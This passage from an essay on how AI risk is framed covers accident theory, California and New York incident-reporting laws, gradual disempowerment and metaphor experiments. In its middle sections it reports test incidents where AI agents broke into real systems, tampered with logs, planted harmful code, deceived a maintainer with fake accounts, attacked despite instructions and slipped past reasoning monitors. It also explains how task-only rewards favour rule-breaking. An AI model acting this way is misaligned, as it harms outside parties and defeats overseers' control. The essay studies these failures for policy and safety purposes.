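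But this method took decades, and many people died in the process. It also relies on an aircraft type staying much the same for years, so that a lesson from one crash protects thousands of later flights, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. Finally, the method needs survivors who can investigate, and the worst AI disasters might leave none.

### Why Perrow expected accidents

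The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that investigators could always learn enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that small failures combine in ways nobody has foreseen and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system works, not because they happen often.

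Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply. Each failure was minor, and the operators' response made sense given what they could see. Perrow added that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that can fail together.

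Matthijs Maas, who later catalogued the 55 analogies for AI, applied this theory to AI in a 2018 paper. AI fits both of Perrow's conditions fairly well. Engineers can't fully explain why a large model does what it does, and AI agents can take thousands of steps before a person looks at them. Automated share trading provided an early warning on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. American regulators then loosened the coupling, in Perrow's terms, by introducing automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares.

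The same approach to AI would mean three measures that don't depend on knowing the model's goals: delays before an agent can do something irreversible, limits on how many systems one agent can reach, and less reliance on a single model across banks, hospitals and power companies.

Other researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that well-trained organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. Commercial flying has become far safer since Perrow wrote. His theory is also hard to disprove, because a believer can say that any safe system just hasn't had its accident yet. Perrow did not use the theory to excuse the people in charge. He judged technologies by their potential for catastrophe and by what could replace them, and concluded that society should improve aviation and abandon nuclear power. People who apply his theory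 to AI have to decide whether to improve or abandon each use of AI.

### Three laws about incidents

Lawmakers have already written disaster framing into AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency and incident reporting for the most capable models. The first was California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

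AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
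- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Developers report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to the online reporting form, which the public can also use.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets similar duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market.

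| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes systemic risk |
| What the developer reports | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; a catastrophe as defined above; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
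| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's deadline for reporting incidents relies on a "reasonable belief" standard, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that make an incident likely, so it can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation.

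Both states also impose duties that apply before any disaster occurs. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Every three months, unless they arrange another schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. But the California bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The plan therefore works much like Froomkin's privacy notices, except that a company can break the law by ignoring its own plan.

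In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of doing so when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). Altman had said it was the first model to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Such accusations have to come from outside because California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, a gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

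Legislators weakened earlier versions of both laws. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California dropped safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. An earlier version of the New York bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, 2025). New York also cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million fine would not deter the $15 million release in the earlier example, even if the company were certain to pay it.

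One part of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does follow the polluter-pays principle, because it makes large developers share the cost of the office that oversees them.

### The hack that California did not count

SB 53's first hard case came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and got into Hugging Face's servers. California said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

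The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains how that could be. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company's servers is not enough by itself. The agents also tampered with logs, which is closer to the fourth kind, but the state would still have to show that they deceived OpenAI and made catastrophe more likely.

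Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. He has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required reports within 72 hours of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had died. These included a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested. The bill was closer to the pilots' system, which includes reports of near misses.

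OpenAI came to a similar view. It asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), although it had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

European law might not have covered the hack either. The EU's list of serious incidents is broader, but the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that a company has not yet put on the market.

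Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a first step. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people unprotected, so the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for better laws later. They also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports this, because SB 53 did not require a report on it even though it was one of the most informative failures of the year.

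Developers' reports will stay mostly secret. They are exempt from public records requests. Legislators and the governor may see only redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the state will publish an anonymized yearly summary. Secrecy can encourage honest reporting, as it does among pilots, but aviation investigators also publish detailed accounts of crashes, and California's law provides for nothing similar.

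### Harm without a date

The words "a single incident" exclude damage that accumulates over many smaller incidents, which a pollution regulator would add together. If a model caused $1 million of damage on each of 5,000 occasions, the total would be $5 billion, but no single occasion would come near the $1 billion threshold.

SB 53 also leaves out whole kinds of harm. Goodwin (2025) notes that it focuses on catastrophe rather than bias, misinformation or privacy. CalMatters adds that it does not cover AI systems that governments use to score people, whose scores can lead officials to deny benefits or accuse someone of fraud. Dutch tax officials, partly relying on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud over many years. Many families fell deep into debt, but the harm built up gradually rather than in a single event.

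People also wouldn't know when to file a report on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI. Pollution is the better comparison for this risk because it can also build up slowly, but a regulator would still need a way to measure lost influence before taxing or limiting it.

Disaster framing can also miss danger that grows without an accident. A model might become able to help build a biological weapon months before anyone tries to use it that way. The published plans and quarterly summaries are meant to catch such cases. But they apply only to developers that have crossed the computing threshold, and more efficient training could produce a dangerous model below it, so California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

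### Safety without an enemy

War language has one clear advantage over these comparisons, because politicians find money and votes for wars. Few people will campaign for a token tax or a 72-hour reporting deadline. But disasters also move politicians quickly. Countries adopted the convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. Pollution has moved politicians too. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while they were still Cold War rivals. Neither had to trust the other's intentions in general or give up an advantage in that rivalry.

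Under both comparisons, governments' work can also continue indefinitely. Environmental agencies and accident investigators judge success by whether the air gets cleaner or deaths fall, not by whether pollution or accidents end, so they don't need emergency powers that last until victory. This approach suits AI, which companies will keep changing for as long as anyone uses it.

Such institutions can keep working during disputes between rival powers. After a Chinese airliner crashed in March 2022, American investigators travelled to China to help, because the aircraft was a Boeing and international rules let the manufacturer's country take part in the investigation. Three years later, though, the Chinese authorities had still not published a final report, and they reportedly refused a request for information, saying its release could endanger national security.

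## Which dangers are hidden when risk is pictured as an enemy attack?

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, doubted the familiar picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly takes over. He expected the trouble to start with measurement. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. An AI system that a police force uses to reduce reported crime could do so by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them. Christiano expected that as AI took over more of the work, the figures would improve while people lost the ability to tell whether their lives were improving too.

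*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes Christiano's warning of a "slow-rolling catastrophe". It also quotes his second worry, that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Such systems would be something like an opponent, but they would gain their power because people already rely on them.

In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up from many lesser harms, which weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario, including manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance,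 lost trust and economic disruption.

The trigger could well be an enemy attack. A cyberattack that stops a country's electronic payments for a day is a nuisance if shops and banks can still use cash and paper records, but a calamity if nobody remembers how. An investigator looking for an attacker would find the hackers but might overlook that the banks had given up their alternatives to electronic payments over the years.

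### How people could lose their influence

Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed account of gradual disempowerment. They start by observing that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't run without people. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because nothing gets done unless enough people turn up for work. This second influence is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

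Pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's cup of coffee because they want wages, and she can afford it because she earns wages too. If AI did most of this work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to make things for people who could no longer pay.

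People could lose control of the economy without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of investment and purchasing may lose to one whose AI decides faster. Students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire and another reason to automate. At best, people live comfortably on shares or state payments but decide very little. At worst, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

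Culture depends on people too, because ideas need someone to believe them and pass them on. An ideology that ruins all its followers tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection against harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and spread most of what people read. Their early example is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the persona spread partly because models reproduced it easily.

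They compare the milder cultural outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and can reach more people than ever, yet their cultures have little influence within the states around them. Human culture could flourish in the same way and still have little effect on what happens.

Finally, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on what people earn and spend. A general strike that stopped all earning and spending for a month would cost it most of that month's revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits later supplied 90 per cent of revenue, the same strike would cost it only a tenth. Rulers of countries that live on oil money already depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government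 with an automated force would not face that risk.

### How one loss leads to another

People who lose influence in one part of life would naturally use another part to get it back. Workers who lost their jobs could vote for a government that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. They would then have enough to live on but would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The burden also shifts if people ask the government to protect them from AI propaganda, because officials then decide what everyone may say.

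Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If this leads to looser rules, they can automate more, which brings in more money for lobbying.

Countries also put pressure on each other, since a government that insists on human officers and officials may fear falling behind one that doesn't. People who describe AI as a race overlook this danger and add to it, because they give governments a reason to hand work over to AI sooner. Hegseth cited the need for speed to justify a transfer of this kind when he ordered that the armed forces should get the newest models within 30 days of release.

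The evidence for the overall argument is still thin. Kulveit and colleagues reason mostly from incentives and history, and their own figures show that labour's share of the American economy has stayed remarkably steady. That is weak reassurance, because the share might not fall until AI can do nearly everything, but it means the economic loss is not yet visible in national statistics.

### No attacker, border or victory

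*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. A war metaphor therefore describes very little of this danger.

Picturing risk as an enemy attack hides dangers that arise without an attacker. A manager may use AI to cut costs, a lonely person may enjoy talking to a chatbot, and a minister may use AI to shorten hospital queues. Their reasons are ordinary, and each system may do exactly what its user asked. A kill switch is little help when no system has misbehaved, and switching off the software that schedules a hospital's operations would mostly hurt the patients.

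There is no border to defend, because customers install the systems themselves. No one could declare victory, because people who wanted to keep their influence would have to keep exercising it every year, as they do with free elections. Defeat might not happen on any particular date, and people might discover it only when they tried to overrule a decision and couldn't.

### Doing harm to finish a job

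A single AI system can also do serious harm without hostility. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes "genie-like behavior", in which a wish comes true in a way the person didn't expect. The article also cites press reports of an Australian who asked an AI agent to book a place in an early morning gym class. The agent hacked the gym's system and removed another customer's booking to free a place.

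One possible explanation is that developers train such agents by setting tasks and rewarding success, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Suppose a developer sets 1,000 tasks, and 10 of them are impossible without breaking a rule. A cautious agent completes 990 and stops at the other 10 to report the problem. A reckless agent breaks a rule in each of those 10 and completes all 1,000. If the developer checks only whether each task is finished, the reckless agent scores higher, and training favours it. An agent can therefore learn to break rules even if nobody asked it to and it has no wish to hurt anyone.

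The developer could instead give full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and none for breaking a rule. Then the cautious agent scores 1,000 and the reckless one 990. But the developer has to know which tasks are impossible and detect when an agent breaks a rule, and both become harder as the tasks get longer.

### Anthropic's intruders

The clearest real cases come from security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Nobody had told it which systems were off limits.

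The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model concluded it was on a copy of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but this may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran parts of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code into a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

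Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic tested whether this belief explained its behaviour. Researchers returned to points midway through the run, edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, and let the model continue. It acknowledged more often that it might harm someone, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy working on the task.

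Anthropic concluded that its models had shown what it calls biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation that Claude had attacked real targets because the model believed they were simulated. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

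A company assessing its own product has reasons to be lenient, and METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating the same incidents. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, so the model seems less open than the summary suggests.

Rewarding finished tasks may be only part of the explanation for the biased reasoning Anthropic found in its training records. The rate of such reasoning did not rise as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

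### Deception without an enemy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more troubling case in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 deceived people. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

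| | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Left open by mistake | Deliberately switched on |
| Usual safeguards against hacking | Off | Off |
| Most serious conduct | Put harmful code into a public library, then used a password or similar credential from a system that installed it | Submitted harmful code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it |
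| Deception | No attempt to hide its actions from Anthropic | Deceived people outside the test |

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

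Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. Many were clearly bad, and all the clearly bad ones supported continuing the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they admit this is hard to establish.

Deception therefore doesn't prove hostility. A salesman who lies about a used car wants the sale and needn't dislike the buyer, but he still cheats the buyer. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the AISI test a severe form of dishonesty. A model that deceives a stranger who is keeping it from finishing a task might also deceive its developer in the same situation. So the AISI case supports planning for capable systems as opponents, even if "enemy" is the wrong word for them.

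Several models showed the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six did so in 8 per cent or fewer, including two that never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs its output stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

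Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. They may have become safer or only better at recognising a test. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had low rates, but when they held back, they mainly cited practical obstacles, so they might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

### "Rogue", "breakout" and "no mercy"

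Many journalists described these incidents as the acts of a villain. In Scientific American, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported AISI's case under a headline about agents going "rogue" again. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue and hacked three organizations". The Indian Express called intrusions by Google's Gemini the "first known breakout by Google's AI".

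"Hacked" is accurate, as was Stokel-Walker's emphasis on deception. "Breakout" is fair for OpenAI's agents, which escaped a closed test environment before they reached Hugging Face. It doesn't fit Anthropic's four incidents, where the outside connection was already open, or AISI's, where the testers had switched it on. Anthropic's models did harm by following their orders for 10 to 34 hours, whereas "rogue" suggests a system that has abandoned its orders for its own purposes.

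Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) implies that the AI thought about the victim and decided not to care. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the models considered real-world harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Often the victim did not come up at all. A developer who sees the problem as mercilessness might try to make the model kinder, whereas fixing inattention would mean training it to stop and check who owns a system before touching it.

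Some security specialists resisted the more dramatic picture of an attack. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post on the software company Sophos's blog, McKerchar wrote that the OpenAI case was "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He drew the same lessons from Anthropic's cases, and Anthropic agrees that those cases would not have happened if it had properly cut the tests off from the internet. But poor containment is only part of the explanation, because it doesn't account for a model that uses the internet connection and carries on after being told that the people at the other end are real.

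### Harm from arrangements

In a 2019 essay for Lawfare, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticized the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the machine or the machine failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises when AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, better sensors and data analysis might allow one country to find another's missile submarines. The second country would then have a reason to launch early in a crisis, before it lost them, even though nobody had misused the AI and it had worked as intended.

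With an avalanche, they wrote, it is often more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows how picturing risk as an enemy attack changes an investigation. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the woman supervising the car had been watching a video on her phone. But Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Arizona had attracted self-driving car companies with light regulation. Prosecutors charged only the supervisor. She was partly to blame, but replacing her would not have changed the software, the disabled braking, the smaller crew or the light regulation.

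Similar problems could arise among AI agents. Suppose a company has one agent write software, a second test it and a third release it. The first may leave security flaws for the second to find, the second may check only whether the program runs, and the third may release whatever has passed. Customers would then get an unsafe program even though each agent did its assigned task.

People often leave problems to one another too. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they alone could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

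AI agents may not behave as those students did, but a company could still test each agent separately, find nothing wrong, and end up with an unsafe team. An investigator who later looked for a bad agent might not find one.

### Policies that restrain one's own side

These dangers call for policies that people rarely propose when they have an enemy in mind. Kulveit and colleagues would begin by measuring slow dependence on AI. Governments could record AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They could also track how complicated laws are becoming, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

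Governments could then require that certain critical decisions be made by people, restrict AI systems from owning property, and tax AI revenue to keep people in important jobs. Kulveit and colleagues see these limits mostly as stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind. They want longer-term research on faster democratic procedures and on AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

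Most of the useful work on misalignment happens inside AI companies. Developers can reward a model for stopping and test it on exercises that have no permitted solution. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality in this way, but it now does. Developers also need monitors that don't rely on a model's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Laws on incident reporting would help other developers learn from such cases if the legal definition of an incident covered them.

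Addressing structural risks requires changing incentives and responsibilities. A company can put a named person in charge of a team of agents. A government can apply the same testing rule to every developer, so that being careful doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage. Two nuclear-armed rivals can agree to leave each other's submarines alone.

Nearly all of these measures slow down or inspect one's own companies, armies and offices. Someone who believes an enemy is attacking will find that hard to accept, because the obvious place to apply pressure is the enemy. People accept sacrifices at home during a war in order to win, and they expect those sacrifices to end afterwards, but a rule that only a human judge may send someone to prison would have to last.

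### Would people let it happen?

The main objection to gradual accounts comes from Jedlička, who argues that they leave out resistance. In the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, he argues, feedback only makes things worse, and society moves towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Kasirzadeh compares the process to a frog failing to notice that its water is getting hotter. Real frogs generally jump out, and Jedlička expects people to react too.

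Jedlička can point to many cases of workers resisting technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded protection from AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies.

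This is a good objection to a smooth decline, but resistance doesn't always work. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of early machine-breaking was often short-lived. Workers later won shorter hours and the vote partly because employers and governments needed them, and the Hollywood strike hurt the studios because they needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this bargaining power. Their argument and Jedlička's may therefore apply at different times. People have a good chance of correcting the process while their work is still needed, but a much worse one once it isn't.

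Jedlička doesn't promise that resistance would go well either. He imagines a bitter conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs to it. The enemy in such a conflict would be other people. Jedlička adds that whether AI really caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whom the public blames.

### Could a sudden takeover come first?

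Accounts of gradual risk may also draw attention away from a faster danger. Kulveit and colleagues deliberately describe a world without sudden jumps in what AI can do. If AI begins to do most AI research, such jumps become more likely, and a system might seize control long before governments finish automating the civil service.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to analyse arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that the two sides differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but seldom over present facts or whether extinction would be bad. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that breakthroughs spread quickly and that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied, in effect,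 that people can recover from a failure of computer security but would have no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

If Yampolskiy is right, a government with limited time has a reason to deal with sudden takeover first, because a slow loss of control leaves years to notice it. Preventing one seldom conflicts with preventing the other. A government can isolate a test network and also count the decisions that AI makes. The two aims do conflict when a government responds to the fear of takeover with a crash programme that hands the most powerful systems to a few officials and companies, or rushes AI into its own defences. It would be easier for an AI system to seize power in a country that had already let AI run its banks and its army.

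## Do the words themselves change what people support?

People who argue over whether to call AI development a race, or an AI system "rogue", assume that the wording changes what others will support. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment, randomly assigning people to read different texts and comparing their answers. If the texts differ only in their metaphors, a reliable difference in the answers must come from the metaphors.

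### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known test dates from 2011, when the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. One version called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city, but the statistics were the same. About three-quarters of the students who read about a beast proposed tougher policing and punishment, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The virus group more often suggested social reforms. Hardly any of the students thought the metaphor had influenced them.

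In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect from the metaphor. They added a version of the text without a metaphor, and in two experiments they asked for people's views both before and after reading. People wanted more enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor again made a difference. The effect may be real, but it doesn't appear every time.

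Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, usually find small effects. Sopory and Dillard (2002) compared metaphorical messages with literal ones and found an average correlation of 0.07 between reading a metaphor and being persuaded. If half of all participants read the metaphor and half of all participants supported a policy, that correlation would mean 53.5 per cent support among those who read the metaphor and 46.5 per cent among those who read the literal version, a gap of seven percentage points. The gap in the first crime experiment was almost three times as large, though that experiment compared two opposing metaphors. Brugman and colleagues (2019) also found small average effects in a meta-analysis limited to political messages.

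A gap of seven percentage points could decide a close referendum, but a two-group experiment needs about 1,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Many studies of war metaphors are far smaller.

### The war on climate change

The largest study of war metaphors, *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017), involved about 3,000 Americans. Each read a short article that described American efforts to cut carbon emissions as a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply an issue. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Responses to the issue version mostly fell in between. The result was the same whether the article emphasised the near or the distant future.

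Both metaphors made climate change the opponent. The study therefore provides some evidence about calls for wartime mobilisation against AI risk, but little about a war or race with China, where the opponent is another country.

Other researchers have had mixed results with similar texts. In *The climate battle in America*, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) adapted the 2017 war article, which included lines such as "This is a war we can't afford to lose." They recruited 63 liberal Democrats and 63 conservative Republicans. The war version frightened both groups, especially the Republicans, but did not make them angry. It changed attitudes to climate action mainly among the Democrats, who were already more favourable.

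If that is right, a speaker can alarm an audience without persuading it. But 126 people are too few to establish a difference between parties. Detecting a party difference as large as the metaphor's effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the effect itself, or around 6,400 people if the effect is typical in size. Gaele and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, which is much larger than the average effect in the meta-analyses.

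Hinić (2023), in a Croatian master's thesis, *Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena*, gave 310 people one of four texts, which called climate change either a war or a problem and set a deadline of either 10 or 100 years. Neither the metaphor nor the deadline significantly affected worry, urgency, willingness to change behaviour or belief that the goal was achievable. However, with 310 people, the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of average size. It also used a convenience sample, and Croatians, who had a war in their own country in the 1990s, may hear the word "war" differently from Americans.

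### The war on cancer

Research on cancer is more worrying for people who want to use war language to make AI safer. In three studies published in 2015, the psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to limit harmful behaviour, for example by drinking less alcohol, and no more willing to go for check-ups. Hauser and Schwarz's explanation is that people associate fighting an enemy with attack, so holding back doesn't feel like a way to fight.

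Many measures that would reduce AI risk require one's own side to hold back. If the cancer result carries over, calling AI risk an enemy could make people more alarmed but less willing to accept such limits. Nobody has tested this for AI. The effect could be weaker, because a voter who supports a limit on an AI company gives up much less than a smoker who quits.

War language does not always discourage prevention. Hinić describes a 2018 experiment by Landau and colleagues in which an enemy metaphor increased people's worry about skin cancer.

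### An arms race in three versions

The most direct test of arms race arguments about AI is from an early stage of the debate. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- A nationalist article argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
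- A second article warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- A third article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

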